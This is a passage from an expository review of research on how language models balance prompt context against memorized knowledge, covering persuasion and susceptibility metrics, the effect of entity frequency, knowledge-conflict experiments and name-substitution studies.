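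Even with careful selection, the memorization ratio has two weaknesses. It can only be used when the prompt conflicts with the model's weights, so it cannot show how much a model relies on a prompt that agrees with them or adds related information. It also doesn't measure changes in confidence. If the sentence about London lowers the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.98 to 0.55, the model still answers "Warsaw", and the ratio is the same as if the sentence had no effect.

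Recent work still measures this dependence by counting answers. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) uses a stubborn rate (how often a model keeps a correct answer despite contrary evidence) and a persuasion rate (how often supporting evidence corrects a wrong answer). The two rates distinguish harmful stubbornness from useful resistance, but neither reflects a change in confidence that leaves the answer the same.

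### Persuasion and susceptibility

In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Kevin Du and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing whole answer distributions, that is, the probabilities of all possible answers. Their persuasion score measures how far one context shifts this distribution for one question:

ψ(c, q(e)) = KL( p(A | c, q(e)) || p(A | q(e)) ) = Σₐ p(a | c, q(e)) · ln[ p(a | c, q(e)) / p(a | q(e)) ].

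Here e is an entity, q is a question with a gap for a name, and q(e) is that question with the entity's name filled in. The context c is the text placed before the question. A is the answer, treated as a random variable, and a is one particular answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used.

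The susceptibility score belongs to an entity and a question. It is the average persuasion score over all contexts, each weighted by its probability p(c):

χ(q(e)) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q(e)) = I(C; A | q(E) = q(e)).

C and E are random variables for the context and the entity, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. A score of zero means the answer distribution is the same for every context.

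The distribution p(A | q(e)) is an average over the contexts, not the model's response to the bare question. Without this averaging, the two expressions for χ would not be equal. If every context in the set shifted the model from "Warsaw" to "London" equally strongly, the susceptibility score would be zero, even though the prompt had determined the answer. The score is therefore informative only if the contexts affect the answer differently.

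Suppose a question asks whether two people are friends or enemies. In one context the first person hugs the second, and in the other she slaps him. The two contexts are equally likely. The table gives invented probabilities of the answer "friends" for a pair of unfamiliar names and for a pair of famous friends, with the resulting scores in nats.

| Names | After the hug | After the slap | Average | Persuasion, hug | Persuasion, slap | Susceptibility |
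|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Familiar | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.02 |

For the unfamiliar pair, the persuasion score of the hug is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. The slap has the same score by symmetry, so the susceptibility score, which is their average, is also 0.37. The highest possible susceptibility with two answers is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. For the famous pair, "friends" remains the most probable answer in both contexts, so counting changed answers would show no effect. The susceptibility score is still slightly above zero because the slap makes the model less certain.

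### Familiar and invented names in six models

Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as a country's capital or official language, from YAGO, a database of facts. For each relation they used 50 real entities from YAGO and 50 that GPT-4 invented, so the singer Adele appears alongside a fictitious Udo König. They wrote 600 contexts per relation, divided equally into plain statements, statements with words like "definitely", and negations. They asked six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each question in two open forms and two yes-or-no forms.

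In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed no significant difference for any relation. One would expect this if resistance to the prompt comes from stored facts, since very small models store few.

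To test frequency itself, the group counted how often an entity and its answer occurred within 50 words of each other in about a third of the Pile. The weak correlation mentioned earlier, −0.23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, is between this count and susceptibility. It is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, so −1 would mean that susceptibility fell with every increase in frequency. A value of −0.23 leaves most of the susceptibility ranking unexplained.

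The plotted scores show a clearer pattern at the top of the range. Rare pairs have both high and low susceptibility, but the highest scores fall steadily as frequency rises. The definition helps to explain this, because one can also write susceptibility as a difference between two entropies (entropy is a measure of uncertainty):

χ(q(e)) = H(A | q(e)) − H(A | C, q(e)).

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer without knowing the context, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once the context is known. If few contexts can change a model's strong stored answer, the first term is small, and the difference can't exceed it. A model is usually more uncertain about a rare name, but the context may not reduce that uncertainty. In the invented example, an unfamiliar pair would have a susceptibility of zero if its probability were 0.5 after both the hug and the slap. A model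 might also give "English" as the official language of any country it doesn't recognize, whatever the prompt contains. Frequency is therefore a better guide to how high a name's susceptibility can be than to its actual score.

The choice of contexts may partly explain the weak correlation. Each entity appeared in only six of the 600 contexts, so 99% of the weight in its score comes from statements about other entities. A context that named the entity was usually more persuasive than one that didn't, but it counted no more in the average. The scores may therefore largely measure how easily unrelated statements distract a model, rather than how readily it accepts new information about the entity.

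The experiment also approximated each answer by its first token. If the stored answer is "New York" and the prompt suggests "New Delhi", the two may share a first token, in which case the score will not reflect a change from one to the other.

### Friends, enemies and the direction of a shift

Du and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort. If a prompt says that Harry hugs Voldemort, a model asked how friendly they are should still draw on what it learned about their rivalry. If the prompt instead says that two unknown people, Susie and Alia, hug, the model should rely mostly on the prompt.

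One experiment used only well-known pairs, some of them friends, such as Harry Potter and Ron Weasley, and some enemies, such as David and Goliath. Each context stated that one loved or hated the other. For the prompt "The relationship between {entity1} and {entity2} is", the 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers were less susceptible to the context for enemies than for friends. This result compares kinds of relationship, not known and unknown names. The reason for the difference is unclear. The experiment did not match the pairs by frequency, so the enemies may simply have appeared together more often in the training data.

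A context can have a high persuasion score even if the model doesn't adopt its answer, because KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction. Du and colleagues compared contexts whose answer the model adopted with contexts that left its original answer unchanged. The first group had significantly higher scores for 59% of relations with open questions, but for only 34% with yes-or-no questions.

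Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, therefore proposed a targeted persuasion score, which measures movement towards a chosen answer. In its simplest form it is

p(a* | c, q) − p(a* | q),

where a* is the target answer, q is the complete question and the second term uses the question without any context. If the sentence about London raises the probability of "London" from 0.02 to 0.60, the score is 0.58. A negative score means that the context moved the model away from the target. A more general version takes into account how close answers are to each other, so that with a target of five stars, moving a film rating to four counts for more than moving it to two.

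The general version can detect effects that don't show in the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models ten reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative, and varied the position of the negative review. By this measure, the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle, but the models' chosen ratings showed no such pattern. The method requires a list of possible answers, so it suits ratings and multiple-choice questions better than free text.

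### Counting how often a name occurs

A test of the frequency effect also needs a measure of how often each name appears in the training data. Errors in that measure can weaken or distort its correlation with susceptibility scores, even if those scores are perfect.

*Exact search* counts a string in the training text itself. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) made this practical for very large corpora with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The two that start with "ana" are next to each other, so "ana" occurs twice. The software only needs to find the first and last match in the list, however many lie between them. Counting a string in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

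The string count is exact, but the string may not correspond to one entity, as with the Buffalo Bills. Exact search also requires a public corpus, such as the Pile, C4 or Dolma, so it cannot be used for most commercial models. For a model still in training, the count should include only the text it has already processed, so Chan and colleagues counted separately for each saved checkpoint.

*Entity-linked counts* depend on identifying what each name refers to. For LMEnt, Gottesman and colleagues marked mentions of more than 7 million entities in the English Wikipedia, using its own links, software that matches names to database entries, and software that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. They then retrieved passages for 1,000 entities and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each passage mentioned the right entity. At least 97% of the passages retrieved with LMEnt did, even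 when many were retrieved per entity. The share fell to 84% for exact searches for the main name, and to 27% for searches that also included alternative names and ignored capital letters, so adding a list of aliases can make a count much less accurate.

Entity linking software can link a mention to the wrong namesake or miss a rare name altogether, so a count of zero doesn't prove that the name was absent. It is also slow. Annotating Wikipedia's 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight powerful processors, and the training text of recent OLMo models is about 2,000 times larger. For questions from PopQA, the number of passages that mentioned both subject and answer predicted a model's accuracy better than page views did.

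*General word-frequency lists* record how often words occur in a broad sample of a language. They are easy to use, but the sample is not the model's training text, and most lists contain only single words, so a full name may have no entry. They also combine all the senses of a word, so the singer Nova would have the same count as the exploding star. Du and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched the Pile, and removed about 200 supposed entities that were mostly ordinary English words. This reduced their total count of co-occurrences by a quarter.

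*Page views* measure how many people read about an entity. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared page views with exact counts of how often each entity appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types, such as people and places, and kept the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent of each type. They also asked the models which of two entities was more popular. The table gives average Spearman correlations with the counts.

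| Entities | Wikipedia page views | Comparisons by the 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Most frequent | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Least frequent | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The correlation of 0.76 overstates how well page views work as a substitute, because Mozafari and colleagues left out the middle of the range. It mostly reflects the difference between very common and very rare entities. Among the rare ones, page views were nearly useless, and for rare people the correlation was 0.003. Page views can therefore separate famous people from obscure ones but cannot rank the obscure ones. They also change after training ends, so a recent surge of interest can make a name look more familiar to a model than it is.

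Counting an entity's links in a database is also a poor way to estimate how often it appears in training data. He et al. found a Spearman correlation of only 0.26 between how often entities appear in Wikidata and how often they appear in Dolma, a pretraining corpus.

### How changeable a fact is

Even an exact count of a name doesn't show whether the training text gave consistent information about it. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this consistency affects how easily a prompt persuades a model. They collected 2,500 static facts, 2,495 temporal facts and 694 disputable ones. They measured how changeable a fact was by the number of edits to it in Wikidata, and popularity by page views. Each question came with two versions of a Wikipedia extract that supported different answers. For static and temporal facts, one version had the real answer and the other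 had a similar replacement.

They counted a model as persuaded if it adopted the answer in the extract after giving a different one without it.

| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61% | 45% | 60% |

The prompt altered all three models' answers most often for facts that never change, although one might expect answers to be easy to alter when a model has memorized several competing versions of a fact.

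Marjanović and colleagues also adapted Du's persuasion score to avoid relying on the first token. They sampled ten answers with the extract and ten without it, grouped answers with the same meaning, and measured the divergence between the groups. For temporal facts in Llama 2, this score had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits and only 0.10 with the subject's popularity. The frequency effect predicts a negative correlation with popularity. In a regression with several predictors, popularity had a small negative effect and the number of edits a larger one, though together the predictors explained only 14% of the variation. Augenstein, a co-author, describes changeability as the strongest and most consistent sign across models that a context will not change a model's answer.

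The comparison puts popularity at a disadvantage. The static and temporal questions came from PopQA, where most subjects are obscure, and page views are a poor measure of training frequency in that range. The models also answered only 7–13% of these questions correctly without an extract. Familiarity therefore had little chance to make them favor a stored answer over the extract, because in most cases they had no correct answer stored.

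The measure of changeability is also imperfect, because an edit may correct a mistake rather than record a change in the fact. Models also gave the target answers for temporal facts a lower probability before they saw the extract, which could by itself make those answers harder to adopt. The study is a good reason to measure changeability alongside frequency, but it compared edits with page views, and a count from the training text might have predicted persuasion better.

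## When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

The most direct way to test the frequency effect is to give a model many false statements, sort them by how often the names in them occur in its training text, and count how often the model gives the memorized answer. Yu and colleagues did this with capital cities. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test on more models in 2026 and found that the wording of the question could matter more than frequency.

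### Common countries and common cities

Yu and colleagues built 62,992 prompts from 248 countries and their capitals, along with six alternative names. They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and four GPT-2 models. Each model wrote a full sentence, and the researchers checked whether it contained the real capital or the false one given in the prompt.

To measure frequency, they searched the Pile's 210 million documents for every country and city. They then sorted the prompts into ten groups of about equal size, from the rarest names to the most common. They had no access to GPT-2's training text, so they used the Pile counts as an approximation.

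The more often a country occurred in the Pile, the more often models gave its real capital. Larger models gave more memorized answers overall, but the increase appeared first for the most common countries and reached rarer ones only at larger model sizes. The exposure hypothesis predicts this order if larger models need fewer mentions to store a fact.

The frequency of the false city also affected the answer. Models tended to give the country's real capital when the prompt named a common city, such as Beijing, but were more likely to repeat the false city when it was a rare one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This was true for both common and rare countries.

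Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, replaced people's names in passages with more or less popular ones and found that their model adopted popular substitutes more often. One might expect this because models often favor probable outputs, and a common name such as "Beijing" is more probable than a rare one such as "Palikir". The pattern was weaker for questions whose answers had not appeared in the model's question-answering training.

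The two results may differ because of the false answers used. In the capitals test, every false city is the real capital of another country. The statement that Beijing is the capital of Poland therefore conflicts with what a model has learned about both Poland and China. The second conflict may be weaker for a rarely mentioned capital such as Palikir. A random celebrity in a passage usually creates no second conflict. Neither study tested this explanation, but a test could use frequently mentioned cities that aren't capitals, such as New York or Sydney.

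### The same test on 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues tested seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models, 11 Qwen3 models and nine of Mistral's Ministral 3 models with 218 countries and 47,299 prompts. The facts came from ParaConflict, a dataset by Li and colleagues, which they also used to test five other relations, such as books and their authors. They sorted the results by the country's frequency but not the false city's, so they did not check the Beijing result.

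Because the training text of some models is private, the researchers took each country's frequency from a general word list based on web pages, Wikipedia and news. A model met their criterion if the Spearman correlation between a country's frequency and the share of memorized answers was at least 0.3, and if this share was at least 5 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth.

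Seventeen models met the criterion, including six of the seven Pythia models but only three of the nine Ministral models. The table shows some of the results. "Base" marks a model without post-training.

| Model | Memorized answers, rarest tenth | Memorized answers, most common tenth | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 11% | 75% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2% | 66% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 9% | 41% | 0.58 |
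| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25% | 24% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 9% | 0.07 |
| Ministral 3 Instruct 14B | 63% | 93% | −0.04 |

The models that failed the criterion did so for different reasons. Ministral 3 Instruct 14B gave the memorized answer much less often for the rarest tenth of countries than for any other group. Frequency made little difference among the other countries, so the correlation was close to zero.

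Qwen3-14B almost never gave memorized answers, so its rate could not differ much between common and rare countries. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, gave them in 9–16% of cases in every group. The clearest exception is Qwen3-Base-14B, which showed no effect of how common a country was, even though it gave memorized answers often enough to detect one (21–32% of cases in every group).

### Why frequency stops mattering in some models

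Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Models trained on far more text may store even rarely mentioned countries so well that extra mentions make no difference. Alternatively, the word list may be a poor guide to these models' training data.

The word list is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same list revealed a strong effect in the four smaller Qwen3 base models, which should have been hard to find if the list matched Qwen3's training text badly. Country names also differ so much in frequency, as the counts by Chan and colleagues show, that even a rough list can probably separate the most common from the rarest. The list may still misplace individual countries, since "Turkey", "Jordan" and "Chad" have other meanings.

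The amount of training text can't explain the pattern alone either, because Qwen3-Base-4B trained on as much text as Qwen3-Base-14B. Model size can't explain it alone, because Pythia-12B is almost as large as Qwen3-Base-14B and shows one of the strongest effects. But Pythia-12B trained on less than 1% as much text as Qwen3-Base-14B, so a model may need to be large and to train on a lot of text to store rare facts as well as common ones.

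Better storage of rare facts explains only part of the change. Between the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models, memorized answers rose from 9% to 25% for the rarest countries, as expected if the larger model stores rare facts better. But they fell from 41% to 24% for the most common countries, where the larger model repeated more false statements.

### Wording, passages and post-training

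Fouilhé and colleagues also changed other features of the prompt and the model. The table gives the lowest and highest effects they report, in percentage points. The rows measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Change | Answers counted | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the rarest to the most common tenth of countries | Memorized | −8 (Qwen3-1.7B) | +64 (Qwen3-Base-4B) |
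| Adding post-training (capitals only) | Memorized | −26 (Qwen3-14B) | +57 (Ministral 3 Instruct 3B) |
| From the least to the most favorable of five question wordings | Memorized | +7 (a GPT-2 model) | +95 (Qwen3-14B) |
| Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage | In-context | +1 (two GPT-2 models) | +57 (Qwen3-Base-8B) |
| Adding 128 tokens of unrelated prose | In-context | −39 (Ministral 3 Base 3B) | +64 (Pythia-2.8B) |

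Question wording had the largest effect, with a maximum of 95 percentage points across all 31 models. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives the maximum as 80, which matches a separate analysis of Pythia models alone. After a false statement, Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital 95% of the time when the prompt continued in the form "Of course, the capital of Poland is", but never when it continued in the form "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:".

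Qwen3-14B had therefore stored the capitals, but the question format kept it from using them. The frequency analysis used this same format, so its result for Qwen3-14B provides little evidence about other wordings. With "Of course", nearly all answers come from memory, so frequency again can make little difference. The plain continuation "The capital of Poland is" would be a better test, because this model gave memorized answers to it 71% of the time.

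Every model chose the false answer more often when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens supported it than when a single sentence did. The median increase across the six relations was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coherence may not be the only reason, because a passage can also repeat its claim. Simply stating the false capital twice made every Pythia model prefer it in 85–97% of cases.

Placing unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it in many Qwen3 and Ministral models. When the prose came before the false statement instead, Pythia-2.8B preferred the false capital only 41% of the time. This is surprising because one might expect a model to copy most readily from the sentence just before the question.

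A model can also copy a name from a sentence without processing what the sentence means. When the prompt stated that a city was *not* the capital, Pythia-160M still preferred that city in 97% of cases. Pythia-12B did so in 9%, compared with 51% when the prompt falsely stated that the city was the capital. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a false sentence cut Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4%, but accuracy also fell when the added sentence was true. Some of the errors after a false sentence may therefore come from distraction.

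Averaged over the six relations, post-training reduced memorized answers by 13 points in Qwen3 and by 5 in Ministral's reasoning models, but raised them by 21 in Ministral's instruction-following models. For book authors, the change was −60 points in Qwen3-8B and +62 in Ministral 3 Instruct 8B. Kim and colleagues' finding that instruction training made Pythia and OLMo follow the prompt more often therefore doesn't hold for all models. Fouilhé and colleagues gave all the models plain text without their usual chat format and allowed only ten tokens for an answer, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering.

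### Following the prompt or not knowing the fact

Larger models gave more memorized answers for all six relations, with correlations from 0.43 for official languages to 0.81 for book authors and company founders. This result is harder to interpret because larger models also have more stored answers, and a model with no stored answer may repeat the prompt. When the prompt contained no false statement, accuracy across the six relations rose from 13% in Pythia-160M to 53% in Pythia-12B.

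The correlation with model size was weakest for official languages and capitals, which even fairly small models know well. Much of the size effect for authors and founders is probably due to smaller models not knowing the facts, although a moderate effect remains where the models know nearly all of them.

Rare countries raise the same problem, because a model may never have learned their capitals. For Pythia-12B, missing knowledge can't account for the whole frequency effect. The model recalled at least 85% of the capitals, so even if all the ones it missed belonged to the rarest countries, they would fall within the bottom two of the ten frequency groups. But the share of memorized answers still rose from 35% in the fourth group to 75% in the tenth.

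So the frequency of a country's name in training data seems to affect which answer a model gives, even when the model has learned the fact. A cleaner test would keep only the capitals that each model recalls correctly when the prompt contains no false statement, and compare frequently and rarely mentioned countries within that set.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Longpre and colleagues concluded in 2021 that models relied too heavily on memory and ignored the passages they were given. They trained T5, a Google model, to answer questions using a retrieved passage. For questions from the training set, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% in a version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion.

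Much of this reliance came from training. The search system often retrieved passages that did not contain the answer, and the worse these passages were, the more the trained model later ignored retrieved passages. When the group added passages with altered answers to the training data, the ratio for training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Kim and colleagues later found that small models also learned to rely on their weights when the context during training contained errors.

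Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reached a different conclusion with chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked each model a question and had it write its answer with supporting background. They then contradicted that answer in two ways. In the first, they replaced the name in the model's own text, which produced text that, for example, placed the Washington Monument in "London, USA's capital". In the second, they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer.

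The same models mostly kept their answers after the crude replacement but changed them after the fluent passage. When all the evidence supported the false answer, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, since a text about Washington still contains many clues that point to Washington after the replacement.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) summarizes this result by calling models' earlier reliance on memorized answers an artifact of crude substitutions. That goes too far for Longpre and colleagues' models, because better training nearly eliminated this reliance while the substitutions stayed just as crude. The number of passages may also matter, but *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that 2–15% memorization remained even after its researchers altered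 every passage.

The models that Xie and colleagues tested kept their memorized answers much more often when the prompt contained evidence for both answers. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT's memorization ratio rose to 43% and GPT-4's to more than 60%. The tendency was stronger for popular subjects, and GPT-4 kept its original answer for 80% of the most popular questions. This frequency effect appeared in a realistic setting, since searches often return pages that disagree. However, the model itself had written the passage supporting its memorized answer, which may have made that passage more persuasive. The order of the passages also affected the ratio, which for Llama 2 7B was 33% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 83% when it came second.

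### Testing the three-regime account

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* argues that studies of conflicts between prompts and learned knowledge disagree because they tested different situations. If a prompt contains only a contradicting document, the quality of the document should determine the answer. If the model's own answer is also present, how firmly training established the fact should matter most. If the task specifies a source, the instruction should determine the answer.

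The paper tested this account on five models with 450 PopQA questions, divided into three groups by the subject's Wikipedia page views. In one condition, a false sentence came just before the question. In another, the model answered the question first, and the user then replied that a new source disagreed, followed by the false sentence. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

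| Model | False sentence alone, least popular | False sentence alone, most popular | After its own answer, least popular | After its own answer, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% |

When the false sentence stood alone, popularity made little difference in four of the models. After the model had given its own answer, popularity made a large difference in four of the models. This matches the account and means that some recent commercial models do show the frequency effect under the right conditions. Merely telling Claude or GPT-5.5 in a single message what it had said before produced almost no frequency effect.

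The account works less well as a general rule. It predicts that frequency has little effect when the prompt contains only a false statement, but Fouilhé and colleagues found an effect in 17 models under that condition. Llama 4 Maverick doesn't fit either. The other four models accepted nearly every false sentence, so any difference between popular and obscure subjects would have been hard to see. The paper also didn't vary the quality of its false statements, so its claim about coherence depends on the earlier studies.

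Part of the popularity effect may also reflect whether the models knew the answers at all. They answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly to begin with, and the analysis did not separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that drops its answer about an obscure film director may have been guessing. In a related test, Llama adopted the false answer for 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

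Instructions had the largest effect. The paper gave the models 100 questions with a false document. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five adopted the false answer every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer for 6% of questions, Claude for 8%, Gemini for 12%, Llama for 51% and DeepSeek for 71%. Under the second prompt, models were still more likely to adopt the false answer on obscure subjects. DeepSeek's rate was 76% for the least popular group and 39% for the most popular. Claude's fell from 12% to zero, but that 12% was only four of 34 answers.

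### Exposure and consistency

The three-regime paper also tested whether a model resists a false statement because it has seen the correct fact often or because the training text stated that fact consistently. It used page views to estimate exposure and the number of edits to an entity's Wikidata entry to estimate inconsistency. The two measures were uncorrelated among the 450 subjects (r = −0.002). When a statistical model included both, page views predicted resistance and the number of edits did not.

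This appears to contradict *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, which cites Marjanović and colleagues' finding that facts with more conflict in a model's memory are harder to update through the prompt. But the PopQA questions mostly concern facts that don't change, such as who directed a film, while Marjanović and colleagues included facts that do. The three-regime paper also counted edits to everything in a subject's entry, not just to the fact in question, so a correction to a director's date of birth would count as evidence that the director's films were in dispute. Its result is therefore good evidence that exposure matters for stable facts, but weak evidence that consistency doesn't matter.

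### Recent commercial models

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on tasks that required different sources of knowledge. Each model received a passage that agreed with its stored answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

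When the task called for GPT-5.2's own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When the task called for the passage alone, conflict lowered its accuracy by up to 31 points, this time because it relied on memory. When models only had to extract a sentence from the passage, conflict made little difference.

In the three-regime paper, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer in only 6% of cases when told to use its own knowledge. GPT-5.2's 33.7% looks much worse, but differences between the tests could explain much of the gap. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the passage often supported a defensible view. The three-regime prompt contained a single false sentence and a warning of possible errors.

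In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about health, psychology and economics. They kept only the 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, which largely rules out missing knowledge. They then added a document that supported a plausible wrong answer.

The models adopted the wrong answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude resisted most often, while Gemini behaved more like the two open-weight models. Across these questions and two older sets, only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned. Gemini and the open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. The newer questions test professional knowledge and were not sorted by how common a name is,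 so they show how recent models handle contradiction but not whether frequency affects it.

Luo and colleagues also put the false documents into everyday requests, such as drafting a health leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 usually carried out the task, and it corrected the false claim more often than any other model that complied.

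## Replacing names in reading, reasoning and judgement tasks

In a knowledge conflict, the answer shows which source a model used, but most texts that people give a model don't contradict anything it has learned. To find out whether stored knowledge still matters in these cases, researchers use name substitution, which replaces the names in a text and leaves the task unchanged. Suppose a passage gives the founding years of two companies, and a question asks which is older. The answer depends only on the years. If a model answers correctly about Toyota and Honda but incorrectly about two invented companies with the same founding years, the names must have caused the difference.

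The argument holds only if the text contains everything the task needs. Otherwise, replacing the names also takes away information that the model had to recall, and a lower score is to be expected. The new names must also differ from the old ones only in how familiar they are, which is hard to achieve.

### What a swap changes besides familiarity

A rare name usually takes more tokens than a common one. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examined nearly half a million first names in 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The odds that at least one tokenizer kept a name whole were 2.94 times as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the name's frequency. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 49.8% of those associated with men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of those associated with women. *Nichelle and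 Nancy* (2023) had already examined the number of tokens together with gender, race and ethnicity, using 5,748 first names from US voter files.

Names also carry cultural and gender cues. Liu and colleagues used invented names in their travel scenarios because such cues can influence a model independently of any facts it has stored. A swap can also make a text inconsistent. If "Maria" becomes "Thomas" but "she" stays, the reader has to work out who "she" is. If "Berlin" becomes "Velmora", "Berliners" must change too. If dates change, a person's birth must still come before any prize they win.

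Even a consistent swap may leave the original entity recognizable because, as Cohen and colleagues note, a description can identify an entity without its name. For example, replacing the name in "Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon" makes a true sentence false, since the description still identifies Armstrong.

The side effects depend on the kind of replacement. The table shows some for a passage about Marie Curie.

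| Replacement | Example | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Person X | The text no longer resembles ordinary prose, and cues such as gender disappear |
| Another famous name | Frida Kahlo | The model has stored facts that contradict the passage |
| Rare real name | An obscure chemist's | The name takes more tokens and may suggest another culture |
| Invented name | Velda Corrin | The name takes more tokens and may belong to someone after all |

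Results can also vary between two sets of names of the same kind. In *Robustness of Named-Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning*, Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023) tested two models on three reasoning tasks and found that accuracy changed by −2.7 to +8.0 points depending on which replacements they chose. An experiment with a single set of new names therefore can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of those particular names.

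### Common names that made inference worse

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment comparing rare and common replacements. The researchers gave models pairs of statements and asked whether the first implies the second. For example, "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and the same would hold for any country and any food. They replaced each name with a label such as "location X" or with a real name of the same type (a place for a place), drawn from either the rarest or the most common 5% in a collection of news articles. The table shows how many of the valid inferences each model accepted.

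| Names in the statements | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Labels | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

All three models did best with the original names and worse with common replacements than with rare ones. If familiar names simply made text easier to process, the models should have done better with the common replacements.

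McKenna and colleagues attribute both results to models using names to look up stored information. A model that has learned that India exports rice tends to accept that conclusion whatever the first statement is. In a separate test, they replaced the first statement with one that didn't support the second, such as "George Bush resided in Texas" before "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The models were about twice as likely to accept the invalid inference if they had judged the conclusion true when asked about it alone. After the names are swapped, the conclusion is new to the model, and a common name brings up a lot of stored information that doesn't support it.

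The swapped statements also differ in plausibility. A model that knows a lot about Helsinki has more reason to doubt that it exports Granny Smith apples, as one statement claims, than to doubt the same claim about an obscure village. Common names may therefore have done worse because they more often produced statements the models could recognize as false. The models may also have become more cautious in general. GPT-3.5 accepted fewer valid inferences with common names, but a larger share of those it accepted were valid (68.8%, up from 62.4%). Under either explanation, stored knowledge about common names hurt performance on a task that didn't require it.

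Replacing names with labels made models rely less on whether they already judged the conclusion true, but it also made GPT-3.5 and PaLM miss many valid inferences. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) proposed instead having the model generate factual examples of the same inference with other names and use them as extra evidence. All the models in the 2023 experiment are now several generations old, so its results are weak evidence about current ones.

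### Zorg and the Zogloxians

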